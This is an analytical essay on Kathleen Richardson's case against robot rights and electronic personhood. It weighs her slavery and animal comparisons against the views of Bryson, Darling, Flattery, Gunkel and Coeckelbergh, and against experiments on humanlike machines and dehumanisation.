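# Kathleen Richardson's Case Against Robot Rights and Electronic Personhood

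## Who Kathleen Richardson is, and what robot rights and personhood mean

Kathleen Richardson is an anthropologist and Professor of Ethics and Culture of Robots and AI at De Montfort University in Leicester, England. In 2015 she founded the Campaign Against Sex Robots, and that work led her to argue more broadly against robot rights, the proposal that some robots should hold moral or legal rights. Some academics defend the proposal, and in 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a version of it that would make advanced robots "electronic persons". Richardson argues that robots are artefacts and property, that they cannot be persons or hold rights, and that giving them rights lowers the standing of human beings.

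### From the robot laboratory to the question of rights

Richardson came to robots partly by chance. In *What the idea of “sex robots” tells us about prostitution* (2017), an interview with the anti-prostitution campaign group Nordic Model Now, she explained that she had meant to study Amazonia because she wanted to know why some cultures treat their surroundings as alive. While waiting to hear about a doctoral place at Cambridge, she saw the film *AI: Artificial Intelligence*, in which a company sells a child robot to people who have lost a child or cannot have one. She then found that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were building "social robots", including one called Kismet, and that they hoped people would form relationships with these robots.

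She did her doctoral fieldwork in those laboratories in the mid-2000s. According to Bindel (2025), in *The disturbing allure of sex robots*, Richardson had expected to find machines that would take over drudgery and leave people freer. The robots turned out to be companions. Richardson also noticed how much of themselves the engineers put into the robots. One researcher with post-traumatic stress disorder used a theory of the disorder to design a robot's memory, and another, who had repetitive strain injury in his hands, built a robot hand. Richardson (2017), in *The human relationship in the ethics of robotics*, argues from such cases that a machine mediates between people. She objects when its makers present it as a partner in its own right.

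After her doctorate, Richardson turned to robots as therapy for children with autism, first at University College London and then in DREAM, which the European Union funded from 2014 to 2018. In her book *Challenging Sociality* (2018), she questioned theories that these children lack empathy and prefer objects to people. She also drew on attachment theory, the study of children's bonds with their caregivers, to argue that a robot is no substitute for a human attachment. De Montfort University's *The Ethics of Sex Robots and Harms to Women and Girls*, written to demonstrate the effects of her research, describes all of this work as one long study of "relational others", her term for machines offered as friends, carers or lovers.

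The campaign began in September 2015 with a position paper. Richardson, in *The Asymmetrical ‘Relationship’*, took aim at David Levy, whose book on love and sex with robots drew explicit parallels between paying a prostitute and buying a sex robot. Her reply was that Levy had picked a bad model. In prostitution, she argued, only the buyer counts as a subject and the seller becomes a thing, so a robot designed on that pattern will reinforce a habit of relating to people without empathy. She denied that robots would reduce prostitution, since dolls and other substitutes were already on sale and the share of men who reported ever having paid for sex had still risen, from 5.6 per cent in 1990 to 8.8 per cent in 2000. (Those figures do damage the idea that substitutes must shrink the trade. They cannot tell us what the share would have been without the substitutes.)

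According to De Montfort University, the American congressman Daniel Donovan asked Richardson for written evidence on a 2017 bill against child sex robots, which the House of Representatives passed but the Senate did not. Goldsmiths' *In defence of sex machines* agreed with her campaign that the gendering of robots needed discussion but called an attempted ban wrong. Richardson has said more than once that there are no sex robots yet, only dolls with motors and voice programs. She has always objected more to the idea that a device could take a person's place than to any particular device.

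This is also how she got from sex robots to rights. The 2015 paper mentions the subject only in passing, repeating the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson's remark that people who campaign for robots' rights do not at the same time campaign for the rights of all human beings. That is a fairly weak objection, because it concerns priorities and leaves open whether a robot could hold a right at all. Richardson (2016) went much further in *Sex Robot Matters* and tied the demand for machine rights to the history of slavery. She explained her reasoning most plainly in the interview with Nordic Model Now, where she said that it is wrong to use human beings as tools and that "it is also problematic to say that tools can become like people". In her view, buyers of sex and advocates of robot rights both cross the line between people and tools. People need that line, she thinks, because their protections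 rest on a shared sense that a human being is "fundamentally different from a commodity".

### Moral standing, rights and legal personhood

People debating robot rights often conflate three questions. The first is whether a robot has moral standing, meaning that its treatment matters for its own sake, as a dog's does and a toaster's does not. The second is whether a robot should have a particular right, such as a right of way on a pavement. The third is whether the law should make a robot a person. Answering one does not settle the others, and legal history includes examples of most combinations of answers.

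A legal person is anything to which a legal system ascribes rights and duties. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should robots be granted the status of legal personhood?* (2017), a blog essay on a paper by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and two co-authors, lists the usual ones as owning property, making contracts, suing for damages, and paying taxes and compensation. Legislators can assign these separately, so legal personhood comes in degrees, and the useful question about any proposal is which rights and duties it includes.

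In *Salomon v Salomon* the House of Lords confirmed that a British company is a legal person separate from its owner, so the owner does not have to pay its debts if it goes bankrupt. Companies have this personhood because people find it useful, and hardly anyone believes that a company has moral standing or that winding one up wrongs it.

A river is a less clear case. In March 2017 New Zealand's parliament passed the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*, which gives the Whanganui River "all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities of a legal person", according to Environment Guide's summary, *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act*. Philosophical Disquisitions groups rivers with corporations as things that no philosopher would call moral persons. That may be so, but moral standing requires less than moral personhood. The act describes the river as "an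 indivisible and living whole" with metaphysical as well as physical elements, and someone who accepts that description could well think that the river's treatment matters for its own sake. The river's legal status doesn't depend on accepting the description, so people who reject it can still apply the statute.

Slaves were in the opposite position to companies, because they had the same moral standing as anyone else but the law treated them as property. *Legal Personhood*, an open-access volume from Cambridge University Press, names slaves and women as the central examples of human beings whom legal systems have denied full personhood. The denial was rarely total, since slaves often had some rights and duties, but their legal status did not indicate their moral standing. In response to this history, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights grants everyone the right to "recognition everywhere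 as a person before the law".

A robot can be given particular rights without anyone deciding whether it has moral standing or is a person. In 2017 Virginia gave delivery robots "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". The philosopher David Gunkel, quoted in Inframethodology's *The Virginia Incident* (2022), observes that the legislators were not trying to settle the moral standing or personhood of robots. They wanted the robots to be able to deliver parcels. In The MIT Press Reader's *2020*, Gunkel gives the example of two French lawyers who have proposed a right to privacy for domestic robots in order to protect the data of the families that own them. Neither this right nor Virginia's would also give robots the right to vote.

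### Three outlooks and property relations

Richardson states her position most fully in her book *Sex Robots: The End of Love* (2025). The first three chapters deal with pornography, prostitution and child sexual abuse. The next three, each built around a pronoun, present the philosophy that bears on robot rights.

The egocentric I is the outlook in which one subject counts and everyone and everything else is there for its use. Richardson associates it with Aristotle's account of slavery and with Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". The undifferentiated we began as a protest against that kind of hierarchy. Its adherents stress that everything is connected and distrust fixed categories, but Richardson objects that they go on to dissolve the differences between people, animals and machines. The thinkers she criticizes for this include Donna Haraway, who wrote the *Cyborg Manifesto*, and the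 sociologist Bruno Latour. Her own alternative is I-you attachment, the mutual bond between human beings on which, she argues, an ethical life rests. She takes the idea from attachment theory and from the philosopher Martin Buber. Each person in such a bond is an "I" and also a "you" for somebody else. Caon (2026), in *Property, Personhood, and the End of Love*, a review of the book, summarizes the bond's demands as vulnerability, reciprocity and a refusal to turn the other into an "it".

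Richardson argues that the two outlooks she rejects support each other, although they look like opposites. She made this argument well before the book, in an interview with Murray (2017), *Professor Kathleen Richardson on ethical problems with sex robots*, where she still called the second outlook the "cyborg model". In her account, roboticists came to speak of relationships with machines in two steps. First they reasoned that a machine with a face and an expressive body behaves like a human being, so the difference between the two no longer matters much. Then they reasoned that if a person felt he was in a relationship with a machine, he was in one. The first step follows the cyborg model, in which a machine can replace the human partner. The second follows the egocentric model, in which one party's feeling is enough to establish a relationship, so nobody has to ask whether there is anyone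 there for the user to relate to.

Richardson gave the same diagnosis of robot rights in 2017, writing that arguments for "machine rights" sit between Descartes's mechanical worldview and the cyborg philosophy in which everything is connected.

Richardson calls what the two outlooks have in common property relations. In *The Politics of Love*, a short statement on her personal website, she defines these as "every economic, political, ethical and cultural system where people and things are interchangeable". The definition covers buyers who treat a woman as a thing as well as those who treat a thing as a woman. It is very broad, and broader than her earlier use of the phrase in the interview with Murray, where it meant a way in which Western people think of themselves as property.

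At other times she uses "property relations" in a plainer sense. She writes in the 2017 article that robots "can never exist outside of property relations because they are commodities", and there the phrase seems to mean little more than being for sale. Someone who owns a toaster is in property relations in this sense and has not confused a person with a thing. A reader who doesn't notice the change in meaning will find it easy to agree both that robots belong inside property relations and that property relations ought to end.

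Caon admires the framework and finds it persuasive about sex robots, but questions how far it extends. Richardson treats whole industries as ideologically uniform, and Caon thinks her analysis tends towards "over-determinism". Caon cites empirical evidence against it. One content analysis found much more female sexual agency in queer feminist pornography than in mainstream pornography, and a review of research on LGBTQ+ adolescents found that many use pornography to get sexual information that their schools do not provide. Caon suspects the problem is that the framework is built largely from Western ideas of gender, property and personhood, and doubts that a single model of relationship can ground political ethics in every culture. Caon's review concludes that Richardson's arguments are best read as a normative political position, not as sociology.

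Caon's reservation is about the sex industry, but it also applies to robots. If every proposal to give a robot a right must express either the egocentric I or the undifferentiated we, then the French lawyers who want to protect a family's data must hold a philosophy they never claimed. Their proposal may still be a bad one, but the scheme of three outlooks is not enough to show that.

### The thesis as two claims

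Richardson's case against robot rights contains two claims, which she usually makes together and which need separate tests.

The first is that robots cannot be persons or hold rights. "Machines are always property", Richardson writes, and her university profile, De Montfort University's *Professor Kathleen Richardson*, refers to a "profound ontological difference between persons and things". If this were a claim about what legislatures can do, the company, the river and Virginia's delivery robots would already be counterexamples. The charitable reading, which is inferred from her texts and not stated in them, is that robots lack whatever makes a being a person in the moral sense, and that a law to the contrary would be a pretence. On that reading, ownership alone cannot establish her claim, because slaves were property too. Richardson needs a further reason why a robot's status as property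 reflects what it is, when a slave's reflected only what others did to him.

Richardson's second claim is that granting robots rights harms human beings. In *Sex Robot Matters* she warns that such rights could "begin to redefine the human as an object", and she told Nordic Model Now that a blurred line between humans and machines suits corporations that want to be rid of human rights. This is a prediction about societies, and it could be true or false whether or not the first claim is true. A right that rests on a legal fiction may harm nobody, and a robot might qualify for rights whose recognition left human beings worse off.

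Bryson reaches much the same conclusion as Richardson on more practical grounds. In *Of, For, and By the People*, Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017) argue that the difficulty of holding electronic persons accountable outweighs any moral interest their personhood might protect. Gunkel thinks the question of machine rights requires philosophers to rethink "the system of moral considerability all the way down". Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology and one of Richardson's co-authors on a 2018 paper about robots and autism, defends a relational approach, in which moral standing arises in relations and can't be inferred from an entity's properties.

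## The comparison between robots and slaves

In her 2016 article *Sex Robot Matters: Slavery, the Prostituted, and the Rights of Machines*, Richardson tried to distinguish an owned robot from an owned slave. She began with present-day slavery, citing a United Nations estimate that it affects almost 21 million people, and then asked how a discussion about robots had become mixed up with slavery.

Richardson answers the comparison by going back to Aristotle. In the *Politics* he divided tools into lifeless ones, such as a ship's rudder, and living ones, such as the ship's lookout, and he called a slave "a sort of living piece of property". He added that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. Writers on robotics often quote this passage, and Richardson thinks they have adopted its central mistake.

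### The argument in six steps

Richardson wrote the article as an essay. The numbering here is a reconstruction, and it makes explicit some links she left to the reader.

1. Aristotle held that a slave is a living tool, which a master owns and uses as he would a lifeless one.
2. Slaves resisted their captivity, as Spartacus did when he led a revolt against Rome, and their masters had to coerce them. Tools do not resist, and nobody has to coerce them.
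3. Slaves therefore never were tools. They were people in the power of other people.
4. People who work on robots repeat Aristotle's mistake when they treat people as things and things as people.
5. Arguments for machine rights depend on this mistake, so they rest on "a fundamentally distorted idea of the human as property".
6. A society that gives machines rights may therefore begin to think of human beings as objects, as Aristotle thought of his slaves.

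The argument from resistance works fairly well against Aristotle, though he accepted that war had enslaved some people who were not slaves by nature, and he could have counted Spartacus among them. Coercion is harder for him to explain away, because slavery everywhere depended on force, which isn't needed to make a tool such as a rudder work.

Resistance can't be what makes someone a person, because a slave who never rebelled was no more a tool than Spartacus was. Richardson notes that Aristotle expected a good slave to embrace his subjection. Resistance is better understood as evidence that the slave has a point of view, from which captivity is bad. This reading is an inference, but it fits her statement that subjectivity is "non-negotiable and present in every human being".

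An engineer could program a robot to move away from whoever hits it. The robot would then resist, in a sense, but it could still be an appliance. So Richardson can't rest her case on behaviour. She also needs to claim that there is no subject behind a robot's behaviour, and in this article she asserts this without arguing for it.

Richardson also appeals to Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which begins "All human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights." She takes the phrase "endowed with reason and conscience" to mean that human beings have something intrinsic to them, and "a spirit of brotherhood" to mean that they hold their rights through relations with one another. She admits that the tradition behind this language has a poor record, since Thomas Jefferson owned slaves and "brotherhood" leaves women out. She values human rights law because it forbids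 anyone to treat a person as property.

Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights supports Richardson's rejection of slavery, but it gives much less support to her case against robot rights. It gives rights to every human being but doesn't reserve them for human beings, and companies can hold legal rights without breaching it. Richardson could reply that the rights in the Declaration belong only to beings with reason and conscience, but that would leave open whether a robot could ever be such a being.

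Richardson's evidence that people in robotics confuse persons with things comes mostly from advocates of sex robots. Hugh Loebner, who funded a prize for humanlike chatbots, compared paying for sex with paying for food and clothing. David Levy predicted that robots would express affection more convincingly than prostitutes do, because their makers would program the emotion in. These examples show both men thinking of sex as something one party supplies to another, but they are weak evidence about philosophers who defend robot rights for other reasons.

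The weakest step is the claim that arguments for machine rights depend on the idea that humans can be property. Someone who says that robots are today's slaves and deserve their freedom relies on the opposite idea, that slavery was wrong because slaves were persons. He is right about that, even though he may be badly mistaken about robots. Other proposals have nothing to do with slavery. Virginia's legislators, for example, wanted to get parcels delivered.

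A better objection can be inferred from Richardson's article, though she does not state it there. Anyone who presents robot rights as the next emancipation groups freed slaves with appliances, as if the slaves had also been tools until someone raised their status. Descendants of slaves could reasonably find that insulting, even if no machine ever received a right. But advocates can still argue for robot rights without making the comparison.

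Richardson's 2025 book places Aristotle's mistake within the egocentric I and extends the history of slavery to pornography. According to Caon, she traces the word "pornography" to the Greek *pórnē*, meaning a sex slave. This puts the mistake in a wider context, but still doesn't show how Aristotle's view of slaves is connected to the case for robot rights.

### Bryson's robots as owned servants

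Bryson, one of the people Richardson criticizes in the article, agrees with her on nearly every practical question. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) argued that people should build, sell and legally treat robots as tools they own, and should not design or describe them as anything more.

Like Richardson, Bryson formed her views partly at MIT. In the mid-1990s she worked there on a humanoid robot that didn't function and was little more than a torso and a head with cameras for eyes. People who came by told her it would be unethical to unplug it. According to *The Robot Uprising*, an episode of Molinsky's science fiction podcast, she answered that it wasn't plugged in, and they said that if she did plug it in, it would be unethical to unplug it.

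Bryson argues in her chapter that servants are useful, provided no one is dehumanised, and that a robot can be a servant without being a person. She also argues that it is right for people to own robots, but that it would be wrong to let them think their robots are persons. She explained that by "slave" she meant a servant you own, and "by no means" a person you own.

She had two main worries about treating robots as persons. The first was that people have limited time for social relationships and may spend it on a machine that gets nothing out of it. She allowed that an isolated person might benefit, as isolated elderly people do from keeping a dog. The second was that institutions would use machines to avoid responsibility. When a train misses its scheduled stop at an unstaffed station at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or find a taxi to the airport. An army that blamed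 a robot for a killing would be doing something similar but much worse.

Bryson argued that engineers must not build robots with moral standing, because whoever manufactures a robot will own it or sell it to someone who will, and it is wrong to own a being with moral standing. She also wanted engineers to back up each robot's memory off site, mass-produce its body and avoid a human shape if they can, so that no one hesitates over whether to save a person or a robot from a burning building.

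Richardson agrees with Bryson that robots are property and should remain so. But Bryson thinks engineers could conceivably build a robot with moral standing and ought not to, while Richardson thinks human beings are "inherently different from things, robots, and AI", which seems to imply that engineers couldn't build one. Bryson's rule would then forbid something impossible. If Richardson is wrong, though, her argument gives no answer to what engineers should do, whereas Bryson can still say that they shouldn't build such a robot.

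Richardson's objection to Bryson is to her vocabulary. She writes that Bryson "draws on the language of slavery, and therefore reproduces Aristotle's assumptions". Bryson had already given up the slogan when Richardson's article appeared in June 2016. In an October 2015 blog post, *Clones should not be slaves*, Bryson (2015) explained that she had called robots slaves to stress that they weren't human, because she assumed everyone agreed that humans cannot be slaves. She had since realised that nobody can use the word without invoking its human history, and she no longer used the line in talks.

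Bryson told Molinsky "I regret this now", because people had understood her to mean that robots could be human and that we should treat them badly anyway. In a 2021 note, she wrote that the metaphor "may now seem insane", and pointed out that electrical engineers had widely used similar language. Her original post also discussed *R.U.R.*, the Czech play that gave us the word "robot". Bryson and Richardson read the play similarly. Its robots are workers made of biological material, not machines, and Bryson thought it would be wrong to own them.

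Richardson's objection applies mostly to Bryson's use of the word "slave" rather than to her argument, which still works if "appliance" replaces "slave". Aristotle falsely assumed that a human being can be a tool. Bryson rejects that assumption from the start, when she says that servants are valuable only if nobody is dehumanised.

The objection has some force against one part of the chapter. Bryson compares robots with the domestic servants who worked in about 30 per cent of households in some British villages between 1574 and 1821, and says that professional people used such servants to extend their own abilities. That is uncomfortably close to Aristotle's description of the slave as a part of his master. But she adds that human servants were a bad arrangement because they had goals of their own, which they deserved to pursue. She recommends robots for the job because their makers need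 not give them any goals that service would frustrate.

### Whether rights for machines degrade people

Bryson also shares Richardson's prediction about human beings. Calling something human when it isn't, she wrote, "serves to further devalue real humanity". Her reasons concern time and responsibility, while Richardson's concern is with the category of the human itself. If a legal system recognises a manufactured product as a holder of rights, then being for sale no longer looks incompatible with having rights. (This is an inference about how Richardson's step from machine rights to human objects would work.)

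Richardson's suspicion that blurring the line between people and robots suits business also appears in *Sex Robot Matters*. She doesn't name a case in which a proposal for robot rights has helped anyone weaken a human right. Companies have held rights for well over a century, and human rights law has grown enormously in that time. But companies don't look or talk like people, so we can't be sure from their history what would happen if robots that do were given rights.

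Some people draw the opposite conclusion from a similar fear. Gregory Hampton, who teaches literature at Howard University, told Molinsky that people who treat a thing like a slave are "going to develop certain symptoms", whether or not the thing is conscious. Kate Darling, known for her research on how people treat robots, has used this idea to argue for legal protection for robots, because if cruelty to robots makes people crueller to one another, rights for robots would protect human beings.

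Flattery (2023) gives the most careful version of Richardson's argument in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*. Kant believed that we owe nothing to animals themselves, but that a man who is cruel to them "becomes hard also in his dealings with men". Flattery applies this reasoning to robots. If we regularly mistreat robots that look and behave as though they were sentient, we become more likely to mistreat human beings, and we ought to avoid doing what has this effect. So we ought not to mistreat such robots, and legislators have a reason to forbid it, even when the person mistreating the robot owns it. Flattery assumes throughout that robots feel nothing and have no moral standing.

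One reply is that a habit of kicking robots need not spread, because we believe that a kicked dog is in pain and don't believe this of a kicked robot. Flattery answers that our moral reactions depend more on what we see than on what we believe. In one of Darling's workshops, people played with robot baby dinosaurs for about 45 minutes, and then she told them to destroy the toys. They all refused, though they believed the dinosaurs weren't sentient.

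That is good evidence that people feel something for robots, but it doesn't show that hurting robots changes how people treat each other, and Flattery knows of no study that does. The available comparisons are suggestive at best. The American Psychological Association has linked violent video games to aggression and reduced empathy, but researchers have not established that the games cause real violence. People who abuse animals are more likely to be violent towards people, but a lack of empathy could explain both.

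Flattery lists Richardson's 2015 paper on sex robots among the defences of this argument. The classification is fair, because her campaign assumes that what a man does with a robot affects how he relates to women, which is Darling's main premise applied to sex. But they disagree about the remedy. Darling would have the law protect the robot, while Richardson objects to making it, and in 2016 she complained that those who want to protect humanlike robots to promote empathy are "further confusing the issue of what is a machine".

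### Experiments on humanlike machines

Psychologists have begun to test whether people who see machines as more human also see other people as less human. In *Viewing machines as humans but humans as machines* (2024), Dang and Liu concluded that social connectedness shapes the link between these two views. In *AI-induced dehumanization* (2024), Kim and McGill manipulated how human a machine seemed, which let them test for cause and effect.

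In their first experiment, 195 online participants watched a video of the humanoid robot Atlas. One group saw it dance and the other saw it do parkour, and both read the same description of it as a search-and-rescue robot. The dancing led people to credit Atlas with more of a mind. Participants then rated three plans a company might have for its workers: replacing their meals with shakes, housing them in tiny capsule rooms, and tracking their movements with a wristband. On a scale from 1 to 7, average support was 3.04 in the dancing group and 2.64 in the parkour group, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations. Both groups leaned against the plans, and the difference for the wristband alone was not statistically significant.

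Kim and McGill found a similar difference, 2.89 against 2.46, in a supplemental study with 202 people. This time they described the same exercise mirror either as encouraging its user or as measuring posture accurately. Their *Methodological Details Appendix* also reports that people gave less to charity after exposure to AI agents that looked more humanlike.

Their explanation is that people adjust their idea of a group to fit an example they have just thought about. Someone who has been thinking about a politician in a scandal, for example, will trust politicians in general less. When a machine seems to have feelings, people loosely include it in their idea of a human being. But they still think it has less of a mind than a person does, so including it lowers their estimate of people.

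The second experiment, with 451 participants, tested this explanation. Kim and McGill told some participants that Atlas could also see in infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays, which makes it plainly unlike a human. They then measured how strongly participants agreed that people are, for instance, superficial or "mechanical and cold". The dancing video raised the dehumanisation score from 2.99 to 3.32 among participants who were not told about these abilities, but lowered it from 3.16 to 2.83 among those who were. Seeing feeling in a machine therefore made people think less of humans only when the machine seemed comparable to a human.

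Generosity towards nonhumans does not reliably help human beings either. *Humanizing animals does not reduce blatant dehumanization by children or adults* (2024) found that describing animals as having humanlike mental states did not reduce children's or adults' blatant dehumanization of other people. This doesn't refute Darling, who is worried about cruelty and whose argument doesn't depend on kindness spreading, but it counts against the more hopeful idea that widening the moral circle automatically benefits the people already in it.

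Kim and McGill's results are the closest thing here to experimental support for Richardson's prediction, and their explanation resembles hers. But they measured attitudes and choices after brief exposure to humanlike machines and did not study the effect of legal rights. To test Richardson's claim, researchers would have to describe the same robot to everyone, vary only its legal status, and follow people for much longer. *How AI Reshapes Human Morality* (Guo, Su and colleagues, 2025), a review of the wider field, calls for more research on long-term effects.

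The distinction between rights and resemblance matters because a robot can have either without the other. Virginia gave a pedestrian's rights to delivery robots that nobody would mistake for people, while Atlas affected Kim and McGill's participants without having any rights. A law protecting robots from cruelty might have the effect Richardson fears by encouraging people to think that robots have feelings, but a law letting them use the pavement probably wouldn't.

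The experiments also pose a problem for Darling. Protecting humanlike robots might stop their owners from becoming callous, but if Kim and McGill are right, the robots' presence would still lower people's opinion of one another. Flattery raises a related difficulty without relying on these results, which is that the law would be protecting the machines that created the risk. It concludes that engineers should generally minimise the appearance of sentience in robots, except where that appearance does enough good, for example in health care. Bryson had recommended much the same in 2010. This evidence supports Richardson's objection to building humanlike companions more than her objection to giving robots rights.

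## The comparison with animals, and rights based on relationships

Advocates of robot rights also compare robots with animals. They argue that most people once thought animal rights absurd and many have since changed their minds, so people may also change their minds about robot rights. Advocates who make this comparison claim less for robots than those who compare them with slaves, because an animal can have some rights without being a person.

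Richardson answered the comparison with animals in her article on Martin Buber, which *AI & Society* published online in February 2017 and in print in 2019. Most of the article is about what counts as a relationship, and her argument about animals depends on that account.

### Buber, infants and Harlow's monkeys

In *I and Thou*, the religious philosopher Buber held that people face the world in one of two ways. In the I-It attitude, they experience things and use them. In the I-Thou attitude, they meet another being as it is, and each affects the other. Buber thought there was no "I" apart from these pairs, so in his view Descartes was wrong to begin with a lone thinker.

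Richardson thinks that roboticists also start by imagining an individual with needs, then design a device to meet those needs and call the result a relationship. The 2015 press release for the robot Pepper, for example, described it as happy when someone praised it and scared when the lights went out. In Buber's terms, a person's relation to such a robot is still I-It, because the person is using a thing, however friendly it seems.

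Richardson supports Buber with attachment theory. Infants can't speak or look after themselves, and they learn to do so from people who respond to them as they learn. She uses stories of children raised by animals to show what happens without such people. This is poor evidence, as she partly admits. A 1940 survey of 31 cases gave the ages of only four children, and a missionary reportedly invented the wolf-girls of Midnapore to raise funds. One of her better cases is Ivan Mishukov, who left a violent home at about four and lived with dogs. She thinks he survived because he was already old enough to do some things for himself.

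Her other evidence comes from Harlow and Zimmermann, who in 1959 described taking infant macaques from their mothers and giving them two artificial mothers. One was bare wire with a bottle attached, and the other had a soft cloth cover. The monkeys fed from the wire mother and spent the rest of their time on the cloth one. When they later joined other monkeys, they were distressed and aggressive and could not mate.

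Harlow's monkeys support Richardson's case better than the feral children do. Their attachment to the cloth was one-sided, so a strong feeling doesn't amount to a relationship. But they were infants with no mother, and we can learn little from them about someone who grew up among people and acquires a robot at eighty. Richardson thinks it reasonable to extend the lesson to the whole of life, and she may be right, but Harlow's experiment can't show it.

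She concludes that a machine can't be a partner in a relation, because nothing in it answers the person who addresses it.

### "Machines are always property"

Richardson first objects that the animal comparison leaves out how people learn to love. Someone who loves a dog learned how to love from other people, so relations with animals aren't simply a version of relations between humans. Roboticists then model the relation with a robot on the relation with the dog.

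Richardson traces the mistake to Descartes, who put the human mind on one side and bodies, animals and machines on the other. Anyone who accepts that division will find it natural to treat dogs and robots alike. She points out that a dog feels, eats, sleeps and rears its young, and would do so even if people had never sold dogs. "Animals are pulled into property relations of human cultures", she writes, "but they are not it." A robot is made of commodities, so she concludes that "Machines are always property". She names Gunkel and Darling among those who apply animal rights to machines and calls the result "wholly incoherent".

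The contrast between the dog and the robot is convincing because only the dog has a lived experience for ownership to intrude on, which is what matters to Richardson. That difference doesn't depend on whether something is owned. In 1988 Harvard University obtained a patent on the OncoMouse, which its scientists had genetically altered to develop cancer. These mice exist only because somebody designed them as products, yet they can suffer like any other mouse. An abandoned robot might belong to nobody, and it still wouldn't have a lived experience.

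This matters for the obvious objection that her argument is circular. The law once treated slaves, and in many places women, as property too. If being property were a reason to deny someone rights, any law that made people property would also have justified denying them rights.

The best reply, which Richardson's text suggests but doesn't spell out, is that the law of slavery wronged people who were persons whatever their legal status, whereas a robot that nobody owns is still only a robot. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) make a similar point in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*. They argue that a machine is the wrong sort of thing to have rights, so nobody can give it rights or withhold them from it.

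The reply works, but it turns "Machines are always property" from a premise into a conclusion. That conclusion now rests on the premise that a machine has no experience, so owning it wrongs nobody.

Richardson explains in a footnote that anthropologists prefer "person" to "human" because a person is a being in a web of relations whom others recognise as a legal, economic, social and political entity. A slave whom nobody recognised would not have been a person by that definition. Richardson holds that every human being has subjectivity, so she can't accept this result and therefore can't rest her case on recognition.

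### Coeckelbergh and Gunkel on moral standing

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel reject the assumption that we must find out what something is before we can decide how to treat it.

Coeckelbergh (2013), in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, sets out the usual reasoning as a syllogism. An entity has some attribute, such as the capacity to suffer; anything with that attribute has moral standing; therefore the entity has moral standing. (Philosophers call such attributes "properties", a sense unrelated to Richardson's "property".) He doubts the first premise because nobody can directly observe another being's inner states, and the second because there is no "Book of Values" in which to look up the attribute that counts. The syllogism also doesn't explain why people who know that Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal, is a machine still stroke it, talk to it and take care not to drop it.

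He proposes instead that moral standing develops within relations. By the time people ask about a robot's standing, their language, habits and culture have shaped how it appears to them, and calling it "just a machine" is already a moral stance. He doesn't claim that a person's affection is enough to give a robot standing, and he warns against treating relations as a new set of facts from which to infer it. On whether robots could ever make the full kind of ethical relation possible, he writes, "Personally, I doubt it".

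Richardson and Coeckelbergh both blame Descartes, Richardson for grouping animals with machines and Coeckelbergh for drawing a sharp division between machines and humans. To overcome this division, Coeckelbergh draws on Haraway, whom Richardson counts among the thinkers of the "undifferentiated we".

Gunkel points out that lawyers and philosophers have at various times classed women, children, slaves and animals as things, often on the ground that they lacked reason or some other attribute. He infers that this method is suspect, because whoever chooses the attribute and judges who has it exercises power over those it excludes. He doesn't infer that robots must be reclassified next.

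He also separates two questions that people confuse, whether robots can have rights and whether they should. Devlin (2019), in *Robot Rights, by David J. Gunkel*, lists the four combinations of answers that Gunkel's 2018 book examines. Richardson holds that robots cannot have rights and therefore should not. 王 (2026), in *该不该给AI发身份证？*, a survey of Gunkel's books, uses Bryson to represent the view that robots can have rights but should not, and Darling to represent the view that they should even if they cannot. The fourth view is that robots can have rights and therefore should.

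Gunkel rejects all four positions. He objects to "cannot, so should not" because people who regard technology as a neutral tool can't explain why anyone grows fond of a social robot. This objection fits Richardson poorly, since she has spent much of her career studying that fondness. But the distinction between whether robots can have rights and whether they should does weaken her argument. Even if robots lack the qualities that would entitle them to rights, legislators may have other reasons to grant one, as Virginia's did so that robots could deliver parcels.

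Gunkel's own approach comes from Emmanuel Levinas, who held that another person's face makes a demand on us before we know what that person is. Levinas meant human faces, and Gunkel extends the idea to machines. In *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023), he argues that robots are neither persons nor things. He also rejects a third category modelled on Roman slave law, in which a slave was a thing that could manage money. These arguments don't commit him to robot rights. Asked whether robots can or should have rights, he wrote in The MIT Press Reader, "I honestly can't answer that question."

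Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, restate their shared view that people first decide who matters and then "find" the attributes that justify the decision. They hold that a robot's standing depends on the part it plays in human society. They answer the charge that this makes morality a matter of opinion by saying that standing becomes a social fact once a community has established it, and no individual can change it at will. That is true, but a slaveholder could have said the same about slavery. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh want to criticise such exclusions, and it is hard to see what they could appeal to except something about the excluded that the community had missed.

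Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's treatment of animals has the same difficulty. They criticise industrial farming for turning animals into raw material, and they hold that the ethical question arises when we face an animal, before we ask whether it can suffer. Yet most hens on these farms will never face anyone who might respond to them. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh can blame the conditions that hide the hens, but hiding a hen is worse than hiding a hammer, presumably because the hen can suffer. Richardson's answer is simpler because she holds that a hen has a life whether or not anyone meets it.

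### What counts as a relation

Richardson and Coeckelbergh have written together about robots in therapy for autistic children. Both start from relations and reject the isolated individual, but they reach opposite conclusions because Coeckelbergh takes seriously any relation that a person experiences, including one with a robot, while Richardson counts only mutual ones.

In *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, Sætra (2021) criticises the relational approach for nearly the same reason as Richardson, although he thinks the question of robot rights is worth asking. He argues that its "relations" are hardly relations at all, because they depend on how a human perceives the robot, and what happens in the robot is "seemingly irrelevant". Writers on animal ethics who start from relationships usually require some mutuality. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh wanted to remove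 humans from the centre of ethics, but Sætra thinks they have put them back there, because on their view nothing has moral standing until a human relates to it.

He also argues that basing rights on relationships still depends on attributes, because people relate to a robot as they do because of its face, voice or fur. He adds that if a one-sided relationship is enough for rights, then so is the castaway's relationship with a volleyball in the film *Cast Away*, or a child's with a security blanket. Müller (2021), in *Is it time for robot rights?*, likewise finds "highly problematic consequences" in the approach, and 王 reports his example of a pencil that somebody cherishes.

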